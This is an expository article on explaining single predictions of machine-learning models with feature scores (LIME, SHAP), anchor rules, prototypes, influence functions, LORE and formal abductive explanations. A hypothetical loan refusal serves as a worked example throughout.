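# Explaining single predictions with rules, prototypes and influential training examples

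## What can explain a single prediction besides feature scores?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past examples and uses them to judge new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a film review is favourable, or which animal a photograph shows. Some models, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough for anyone to read. The most accurate models often are not, and they tend to be deep neural networks or ensembles, which pool the outputs of many smaller models. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives both as examples of black-box models, whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are too complex to read directly. *Stop Explaining Black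 Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, an article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' site, also applies the term to models that may be simple but whose owners keep the details secret.

The demand for explanations comes partly from engineers looking for faults and partly from the law. Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require that people subject to automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*). How much the GDPR requires is disputed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that it contains no legally binding right to explanation, but that organisations should explain their automated decisions anyway.

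A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, while a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to explain itself. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts post-hoc methods with intrinsic ones, which depend on a model that is interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods cannot lower a model's accuracy, because they don't change the model, and an investigator can apply them after something has gone wrong. Critics object that they may misrepresent what the model did. Madsen and colleagues consider this a valid concern and conclude that validating the explanations is very important.

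The best-known local, post-hoc explanations attach a number to each input feature, a feature being one piece of the input: an applicant's income, a word in a review, a patch of an image. The number is a feature score, and it expresses how much that feature contributed to the prediction. (Feature attribution and feature importance are other names for the same thing.)

### How LIME and SHAP produce scores

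*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for text by leaving out words at random, and feeds each copy to the black-box model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the fitted weights as the scores. In one demonstration, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data it had not seen. LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

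Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction, called the base value, and divides the gap between it and the actual prediction among the features. It does this with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for splitting a payoff that several players earned together. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by a sum of feature scores, only this division has three properties. The base value and the scores must sum to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's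 contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall (consistency). They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if a particular weighting of the altered copies replaces the one LIME's designers chose by judgement.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender's model refuses a loan if the applicant has recently missed a payment and also has high debt or a short time in the job. Each of the three features is true of half of all applicants, independently of the others. One applicant has all three, and the model refuses her.

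Three of the eight equally likely combinations of features lead to refusal, so the base value is 3/8, or 0.375. Her own prediction is 1, a certain refusal, which leaves 0.625 to divide. The Shapley score of a feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the expected refusal rate when only the features in *S* are known. For this applicant the values of *v* are:

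| Known about the applicant | Expected refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 |
| High debt | 0.5 |
| Short time in job | 0.5 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 1 |
| Missed payment, short time in job | 1 |
| High debt, short time in job | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 |

The fractions in the formula are shares of the possible orders of arrival. The missed payment arrives first in a third of the orders and raises the rate from 0.375 to 0.75. It arrives just after the debt in a sixth, just after the job in another sixth, and last in the remaining third. In each of these cases it raises the rate from 0.5 to 1, so its score is (1/3 × 0.375) + (1/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.458. High debt adds 0.125 when it arrives first, 0.25 when it arrives just after the missed payment, and nothing otherwise, so it scores (1/3 × 0.125) + (1/6 × 0.25) = 0.083. The short time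 in the job has the same score by symmetry. The scores sum to 0.625, as local accuracy requires.

This calculation is simple because the features are independent. When features are correlated, the result depends on whether one averages over the unknown features as they occur in the whole population (marginal SHAP) or among people who share the known feature values (conditional SHAP). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) notes that the most common implementation uses the marginal version for convenience.

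The scores are correct and rank the missed payment far above the other features, but they do not show that a missed payment together with either other feature is enough for refusal. A second invented lender uses a model that starts at −0.25 and adds 0.917 for a missed payment and 0.167 each for high debt and a short time in the job. The same applicant again reaches exactly 1, and the average is again 0.375. For a sum like this one, with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. That difference is one half for every feature here, so the scores are 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, identical to those from the first lender. Her scores therefore cannot distinguish the two models, even though the first would still refuse her outright if she cleared her debt, while the second model's output would drop to 0.833.

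LIME has the same limitation because it also returns a weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this form when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The scores also depend on how the fit weights the combinations of features. A linear fit to the first lender's model that weights all eight combinations equally gives the missed payment 0.75 and the other two features 0.25 each, a ratio of 3 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 for SHAP. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues more generally that the Shapley framework implicitly assumes that contributions add, and that researchers rarely validate its assumptions before applying the formula.

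### The same refusal in three other formats

The lender could instead give the applicant the rule that the model refuses anyone with a recent missed payment and high debt. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call such a rule an anchor, meaning an if-then rule that holds for the explained input and, with high probability, keeps the model's prediction the same when everything else varies. Its precision is the share of sampled inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs to which the rule applies. "Missed payment" alone covers half of the applicants but has a precision of only 0.75, well under the paper's threshold of 0.95. Adding high debt raises precision to 1 and reduces coverage to a quarter. Adding the third feature keeps precision at 1 but halves coverage to an eighth, so the two-part rule is better. With many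 features, finding the best rule takes a search algorithm.

A rule gives conditions that are enough to determine the prediction, and it is clearer when a rule applies than when a score does. In one example from *Anchors*, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", so a reader might expect "not" to have a positive effect in "not good" too. The rules, called anchors, used the whole phrases "not bad" and "not good" instead. Anchors were also found for a model of 400 decision trees trained on real data from the Lending Club website. In one of them, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

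A rule can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, however. In the invented case, "missed payment and short time in job" is another anchor with the same precision and coverage. An applicant who receives only the rule about debt might pay the debt off, apply again, and be refused again because of the short time in the job, even though the rule was true. The rule also doesn't show how much each of its conditions weighs, as feature scores do.

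The lender could also show her other applicants. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presented MMD-critic, a method for selecting prototypes, which are real examples that each represent many others, and criticisms, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. From the lender's files, it might pick two typical refused applicants as prototypes, one with a missed payment and high debt, the other with a missed payment and a new job. As a criticism, it might add a refused applicant with unusually large savings, who resembles neither of them. MMD-critic describes a collection of cases. Kim's slides on the method use the question "What's the data like?", and Bodria and colleagues class it as a global method. It helps with a single refusal only when somebody sets the chosen examples beside the case in hand. Even then, the applicant has to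 work out what the examples have in common, and she may settle on the missed payment or notice instead that both prototypes rent their homes.

For the last format, suppose that nobody wrote down the lender's rule and the model learned it from records of past loans. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observed that other methods treat the trained model as fixed. They instead traced the model back to its training data, asking how a prediction would change if a given example had been left out. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without the example and measures the difference. This is too slow to repeat for every example, so Koh and Liang used an influence function, a formula that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight.

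The applicant might then see three past borrowers with missed payments and high debt who defaulted, and one with the same profile who repaid in full. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the technique to text, explains what the signs mean. Removing an example with positive influence, such as one of the defaulters, would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with negative influence would raise it. The most influential examples are not always the most similar to the case. Examples that the model fits badly have more influence. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

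Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the result. For this applicant, the counterfactual is a record without the recent missed payment. An anchor instead describes conditions that keep the refusal in place.

Surveys classify these formats differently. Bhatt and colleagues define local explanation by three questions: which feature mattered most, which training example mattered most, and what minimal change to the input would change the output. A sufficient rule answers none of these questions. Madsen and colleagues group anchors with LIME and SHAP as explanations by input features, while Bodria and colleagues put them in a separate class of rules. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists rules and examples as separate explanation types, alongside feature importances and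 counterfactuals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates methods that score every feature from methods that look for a subset of features sufficient to preserve the output.

The alternatives to feature scores appeared over about two years, alongside the feature-score methods. LIME and MMD-critic both date from 2016. Koh and Liang published their work on influence functions in 2017, the same year as SHAP and the counterfactual proposal. The three researchers who built LIME published anchors in 2018. Some of the underlying mathematics is much older. Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953, and statisticians have used influence functions in robust statistics since around 1980.

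## How is a sufficient if-then rule found?

The rule in the loan example was easy to write down because the lender's logic was visible. With a black-box model, finding the rule requires altering the input many times and recording the model's output each time. Ribeiro and colleagues published an algorithm for this in *Anchors*.

### The definition of an anchor

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the input and *D* for the perturbation distribution, the procedure that generates altered versions of *x*. A rule *A* is a list of conditions that *x* satisfies. *A*(*z*) equals 1 when an altered input *z* satisfies all of them, and 0 otherwise. The rule's precision, the share of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as *x*, is then

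$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

The rule is an anchor if its precision reaches the threshold τ, 0.95 in the paper.

Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so Ribeiro and colleagues estimate it from samples and require that

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with δ at 0.05. The threshold τ leaves room for exceptions to the rule, while δ leaves room for an unlucky sample that makes a rule look better than it is.

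Many rules can pass this test. A rule that repeats every feature of *x* always passes, but it is useless for any other case. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the rule with the largest coverage, which in the same symbols is

$$\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

An earlier version of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest passing rule instead, using length as a proxy for the reader's effort. Short rules usually cover more, but one condition that holds for 5% of applicants covers fewer people than two independent conditions that each hold for half.

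### Why an exact search is out of reach

A sentence of 20 words allows 2²⁰ possible rules, a little over a million, and each further word doubles the number. Checking even one rule exactly can be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied a simplified version in which every feature is a yes-or-no value and the features outside the rule take either value with equal probability, as in the loan example. They proved that deciding whether some set of at most *k* features is enough to fix the output with a given probability is complete for a complexity class called NP^PP, when that probability is at least one half but less than 1. They place this class beyond the scope of conventional computing. The NP part comes from the number of subsets, and the PP part from the difficulty of checking each one.

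Sampling largely removes the second difficulty if one accepts a small margin of error in the precision, but it does not reduce the number of subsets to search. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, even with such a margin, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where *d* is the number of features and α is any positive number, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of *d*, so the best guarantee a fast algorithm can offer is barely better than doing no search at all. Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, but they can be approximated efficiently in some cases.

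Hardness results like these concern the worst case. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) presents an algorithm that works with any model and has proven guarantees on the length and precision of the conditions it returns. According to the paper, the algorithm circumvents several of the hardness results. The algorithm in *Anchors* has only a statistical guarantee on precision, and it searches for coverage with a heuristic that may miss the best rule.

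### How the search works

The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms candidates by adding one condition that *x* satisfies. It estimates the precision of each candidate, keeps the best, and adds another condition to those in the next round.

Most of the computation goes into querying the model. Using the same number of samples for every candidate rule would waste queries on poor rules and might still be too few to separate close ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull generates one altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the model on it. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so a rule's precision is its expected reward. The algorithm only needs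 to identify the best rule, so the rewards it collects while sampling don't matter.

The search uses KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013), to decide which candidate rules to sample. KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's estimated precision. At each step it draws one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when that upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true precision of the chosen rule is then within ε of the best candidate's.

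The intervals use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which makes them narrow when the precision is close to 1. Suppose every sample so far has kept the original prediction. If the true precision were 0.95 or lower, 59 agreements in a row would have a probability below 0.05, so 59 samples would be enough to test a single rule once. Hoeffding's inequality, which the 2016 version used, is looser and would require 600. In practice, KL-LUCB needs more than 59 because it has to allow for testing many rules repeatedly.

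After the algorithm selects a rule in a round, it compares the rule's interval with the 0.95 threshold. If the interval includes 0.95, the algorithm draws more samples until the whole interval lies on one side.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which carries the best *B* candidates forward from each round. A search that kept only one rule at a time could never undo a bad choice, and it would stop at the first anchor it reached, whatever its coverage. Whenever a candidate passes the precision test, the algorithm compares its coverage with that of the best anchor so far and keeps the one with higher coverage. Adding a condition can never increase a rule's coverage, so the algorithm also drops any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor. The search ends when no candidates remain. In the paper's experiments, *B* was 10, ε was 0.1 and δ was 0.05, and each explanation took from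 a few seconds to a few minutes. They left testing how sensitive the results are to these settings for later work.

Some searches end with a very long rule or with a rule that has no conditions. In an example from *Anchors*, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine of his 12 recorded features because almost any change would have reversed the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case. The empty rule, by contrast, is returned when it is already precise enough. According to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source toolkit that implements the *Anchors* algorithm, this is typical of very imbalanced datasets. If a lender approved 97% of applicants, the empty rule would have a precision of 0.97 for every approval, and applicants would learn nothing from it.

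### The search on the refused loan

The hypothetical applicant has only three features, so the full set of rules is small enough to list.

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
| Missed payment | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short time in job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment, short time in job | 1 | 0.25 |
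| High debt, short time in job | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

No single condition reaches 0.95 in the first round, but a beam of 10 keeps all three for the second. There, "missed payment and high debt" and "missed payment and short time in job" both reach 0.95, with equal coverage. The rule with all three conditions covers less, so the algorithm discards it, and the search ends in a tie. The published algorithm replaces its current best anchor only if a new one has strictly greater coverage, so with exact figures it would return whichever of the two it examined first. In practice it estimates coverage from samples, so chance determines whether the explanation cites the applicant's debt or her short time in the job.

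The tie also shows why the tolerance ε matters. If the search kept only one rule, KL-LUCB would have to choose between two candidates with a precision of exactly 1, and no number of samples could separate them. It would still stop, because it accepts a rule within ε = 0.1 of the best. Ribeiro and colleagues note that near-ties can require very many samples, and they suggest raising ε or δ or capping the number.

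The precision column matches the expected refusal rates in the SHAP calculation because the model outputs 0 or 1 and the applicant was refused, so the share of altered applicants who get her prediction is the refusal rate. SHAP averages the increases from one row to another, while the anchor search looks for the widest row that reaches 0.95. Wäldchen and colleagues also draw this distinction.

### How to alter tables, sentences and images

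A rule's precision depends on which altered inputs the algorithm tries, and the method for producing them differs with the type of data.

For a table, the algorithm keeps the features in the rule fixed and takes all the other values together from a randomly sampled real record in a validation dataset, which the model did not train on. The usual implementations first divide numerical features such as age into ranges, so that a condition can be "aged 28 to 37". The rules can reveal a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model made of 400 decision trees to predict whether people leaving prison would be rearrested. One anchor for a predicted rearrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", and they concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

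For text, a condition is the presence of a word. The rule "not bad" came from the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a neural network classified as positive. The algorithm replaces words outside the candidate rule with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. With "not" and "bad" fixed, it might produce "This film is not bad" or "That actor was not bad", and the prediction almost always stays positive. If only "bad" is fixed, replacing "not" can change the prediction, so the rule needs both words.

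Ribeiro and colleagues found a more troubling anchor in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They altered the question but left a photograph of a dog unchanged, and the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog". The model gave that answer even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

An image has no words to replace, so the algorithm first divides it into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with part of another picture. The anchor for a photograph that the Inception-V3 network classified as a beagle consisted of several parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues then looked at composite images that the network still classified as a beagle with over 90% confidence. In some of them, the beagle had no legs, was underwater or in the sky, or had a human body.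 The researchers acknowledge that these images are quite unrealistic and that anchors from this procedure can't be used to compare explanations across images. But the composites show that the network could classify an image as a beagle without features that people would consider essential.

The software people run does not always follow the paper. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the official code for text. By default, it replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK" with a probability of one half, without looking for similar words. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that these replacements produce meaningless sentences, which can mislead a classifier. The code also looks for the shortest passing rule and does not compute coverage, since the user may not have a collection of documents to compute it from.

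They also proved what an idealised version of this search, one that examines every rule, finds for a simple class of models. These models multiply each word's count by its rarity across documents and by a weight for that word, then add up the results. For long enough documents, the search adds words in order of their rarity-adjusted weights, starting with the largest positive one, until the rule's precision passes the threshold. The anchor is therefore roughly the top of a ranked list of feature scores. In experiments with restaurant reviews, the anchor and the predicted list of words had an average overlap of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.82 for reviews that the model classified with less than 75% confidence. The overlap was lower for confident predictions because many short rules pass the test in those cases and the official code picks among them at random.

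### Predicting the model from its explanations

A good explanation should let its reader predict what the model will do with other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this first with simulated users and then with 26 students. For the simulated users, they used three tabular datasets, on income, rearrest and Lending Club loans, and trained three models on each: a logistic regression, a set of 400 gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They explained each model's prediction for every case in a validation set and applied each explanation to a separate test set.

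A simulated user of anchors predicts only where the rule applies. It is less clear how a person would apply a LIME explanation to a new case, so Ribeiro and colleagues simulated two kinds of LIME user. A naive user applies the weights to every case. A tuned user predicts only when the weights give a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set for each model so that the precision matched that of anchors. All figures in the table are percentages.

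| Dataset and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
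| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Two of the anchor precisions fall slightly below 95%. This can happen despite the guarantee, which applies to altered inputs made from the validation data, because the simulated users faced different cases.

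The precision columns are not directly comparable, since the naive LIME user predicts every case while the anchor user makes no prediction for at least 71% of them. Much of the advantage of anchors comes from skipping those cases. The tuned LIME user is a fairer comparison, and it covers more cases than anchors for five of the nine models. Ribeiro and colleagues reply that no real person could be this user, because they chose the thresholds by looking at the test answers. The thresholds also ranged from 67% to 91%, often differing widely between models on the same dataset. On this evidence, anchors add a statement of where the explanation applies, but they do not consistently cover more cases.

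### Covering more of a model with a few anchors

An anchor that covers 5% of cases explains little of a model's overall behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore looked for a small set of anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible. Their method starts with the anchor that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most cases not yet covered.

In the hypothetical lender's model, an approved applicant with no missed payment would get the anchor "no missed payment". This rule covers half of all applicants, so the method takes it first. "Missed payment and high debt" comes next and brings the total to 0.75. "Missed payment and short time in job" also covers a quarter of applicants, but half of those have high debt and are already covered, so it adds only 0.125. The last eighth of applicants missed a payment but have neither high debt nor a short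 time in the job. Their anchor, "no high debt and no short time in job", completes the set, so four rules describe the whole model.

Coverage is submodular, meaning that adding rules to a set never increases how much coverage a further rule would add. This guarantees that the step-by-step choice reaches at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of rules. On the rearrest data, the average anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% of cases, but 10 well-chosen ones covered about 50%. In the earlier experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions. They noted that the models behaved simply over a large part of these datasets, which makes them well suited to rules.

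For text, the equivalent is to find the words that matter most across a collection of documents. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, note that the naive approach runs a slow algorithm on each word of each document, which is infeasible in a short session of analysis. They devised faster ways to find the top words. They also built a probabilistic model that corrects for noise in the anchor algorithm and for a bias towards frequent words that have little effect.

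### LORE: a rule with its exceptions

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues designed LORE to explain a decision with a rule and counterfactuals (*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, 2018). It handles yes-or-no decisions on tabular data.

LORE starts by generating about 1,000 artificial cases near the input with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm begins with copies of the input, swaps feature values between pairs of cases, and changes some values at random. It favours cases that are close to the input without being identical to it and that receive the desired decision from the black-box model. LORE runs the algorithm twice, for 10 generations each time, once for cases with the same decision as the input and once for cases with the opposite one. This produces a balanced set concentrated near the boundary between the two decisions.

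LORE then fits a decision tree to these cases and takes the explanation from it. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is denied a loan. His path through the tree gives the rule "if age is 25 or under, job is clerk and income is 900 or less, then deny the loan". The paths that end in approval show what would have to change. LORE returns the two that need only one change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and drops two others that need two changes each.

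For the hypothetical lender's applicant, a tree that tests the missed payment, then the debt, then the time in the job would yield the rule about debt and a counterfactual in which her record has no missed payment. The counterfactual would direct her attention to the missed payment rather than the debt.

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with anchors on data about income, criminal risk and credit in Germany. Both methods had high and very similar average precision, although LORE has no precision threshold to set, and LORE's coverage was consistently better. The researchers also repeated each explanation 10 times and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical features. For a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the overlap on the German data was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for anchors, but on the criminal-risk data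 it was 0.71 and 0.70. LORE also does not need numerical features to be divided into ranges beforehand, because the tree finds the cut-off points.

These comparisons come from the paper that introduced LORE, which also reports, but does not stress, a weakness in the method. The rule and the counterfactuals describe the tree, which only imitates the black-box model. The tree agreed with the model on 96% of the inputs to be explained. When the tree predicted that altering a case would reverse the decision, however, the model agreed only 59% of the time. Four simpler ways of generating nearby cases did worse, scoring between 35% and 50%. Still, an applicant who followed LORE's advice exactly would have been refused again in about two cases out of five. The anchor algorithm produces no counterfactuals, and it measures precision by querying the model directly.

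### Making the search faster

Finding an anchor is slow when each query to the model takes a lot of computation. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a single explanation can take several hours in certain settings, and that repeated queries to large language models also cost money. The standard algorithm spends most of its time sampling altered inputs, and it starts from scratch for each new input, even if it has just explained a very similar one.

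MAnchors stores a rule from an intermediate stage of each search, when the rule's precision has reached 0.8 and its coverage is still wide. For a new input, it looks for the most similar input it has already explained. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the intermediate rule. Otherwise, it takes the stored rule and replaces each feature with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, "best" from "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" could become "nice" in a sentence about a helpful man. MAnchors then resumes the ordinary search from the adapted rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

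The speedup was largest for the slowest model. When Yu and colleagues used the language model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to judge film reviews, the average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59, with 87% fewer samples. The search ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast for three income models, a random forest for film reviews and an image classifier. For a second language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, it ran 4.6 and 2.9 times as fast on two text datasets. The faster search produced slightly worse rules. With Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4, because an adapted rule sometimes contains a condition that is unnecessary for the new input.

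These experiments used a δ of 0.6, which Yu and colleagues describe as the default for anchors, although the original paper used 0.05. Under Yu and colleagues' definition, a δ of 0.6 requires only a 40% probability that a rule meets the precision threshold. The comparison between the two algorithms is still fair if both used the same setting, but a search that required 95% certainty would need more samples and take longer than the reported times.

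Lopardo and colleagues found a different shortcut for neural networks that classify reviews. The words in an anchor largely matched those to which the output was most sensitive, after the same adjustment for rarity, so a program can calculate that sensitivity directly instead of searching. But this requires access to the inside of the network, which the anchor algorithm was designed not to need.

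## How far can a rule's guarantee be trusted?

An anchor's precision is measured on altered inputs, so it depends on how the algorithm alters them. Suppose the hypothetical lender moves into a market where 98% of applicants have high debt, while a missed payment and a short time in the job are still true of half of them. The model has not changed. It refuses anyone with a missed payment unless the person has neither high debt nor a short time in the job, and only 1% of applicants (0.02 × 0.5) now have neither. "Missed payment" alone therefore has a precision of 0.99, up from 0.75, and becomes an anchor. It also covers half of all applicants, so the search selects it over the two-condition rules. The single condition becomes an anchor once 90% of applicants have high debt, when its precision reaches exactly 0.95.

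An applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a long time in the job satisfies the new rule, yet the model approves her.

The guarantee is most useful when the altered inputs resemble the cases to which the reader will apply the rule. In the simulated-user tests of Ribeiro and colleagues, the new cases came from the same datasets as the altered ones, and the rules remained precise. Such resemblance is hard to achieve even for tables, because the algorithm combines the rule's conditions with the rest of a real record and can, for example, put "husband" in a woman's record. Ribeiro and colleagues list realistic perturbation distributions as an open problem and note that it affects every explanation method that alters inputs, including LIME.

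### Rules without exceptions

Researchers in formal logic define a sufficient rule without any distribution. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call a set of features *S* a weak abductive explanation if every possible input that shares the explained input's values on *S* gets the same prediction:

$$\forall z:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Bigr) \Rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

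If no feature can be left out of *S*, it is an abductive explanation, also called a prime implicant. In the loan example, "missed payment and high debt" and "missed payment and short time in job" are both abductive explanations, whatever share of applicants have high debt. "Missed payment" alone is not, if even one applicant with low debt and a long time in the job is possible.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, compute these explanations with a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a set of constraints or proves that none exists. They translate the model into a logical formula and start with all the features of the input. They drop one feature at a time and use the solver to search for an input that matches the remaining features but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the feature stays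 out.

For the refused applicant, the missed payment has to stay in the rule, because the model approves people who have high debt and a short time in the job but no missed payment. The high debt can be dropped, because the other two features still guarantee a refusal. The short time in the job then has to stay, because a missed payment alone doesn't guarantee one. The resulting rule is "missed payment and short time in job". Testing the features in a different order would have given the rule about debt instead.

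Unlike the anchor algorithm, this procedure needs access to the inside of the model.

### Checking anchors against every possible input

The same solver can check an anchor in one step, by looking for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, the anchor algorithm returned "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins" as enough for the prediction "reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model's amphibian score is higher for animals without a tail, and the rule does not mention tails. The proven explanation has six conditions, including having a tail and having no legs.

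They then trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3, and checked the explanation of every distinct case. They also checked LIME by treating its highest-scoring features as a rule. The condition counts are averages.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME feature sets with a counterexample | Conditions in an anchor | Conditions in a proven explanation |
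|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lending model is the exception because it is simple enough that one or two conditions, such as a low credit score, determine most of its predictions.

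Ignatiev and colleagues count a rule as failing if it has even one exception, but a rule with a precision of 0.99 has exceptions by definition. These percentages therefore do not measure how often anchors break their own guarantee. The exception may also be a person who could not exist, because the encoding ensures that each categorical feature has exactly one value but does not rule out combinations of features that never occur together. The experiment does establish that most anchors are not logically sufficient, and readers should not treat them as if they were.

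A fairer test of the guarantee is to measure how many exceptions the rule has. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so a program can translate the network into a formula in true-or-false logic. They estimated what fraction of the inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction as the input being explained. They used a program that approximates the counts because exact counting was not feasible even for small models.

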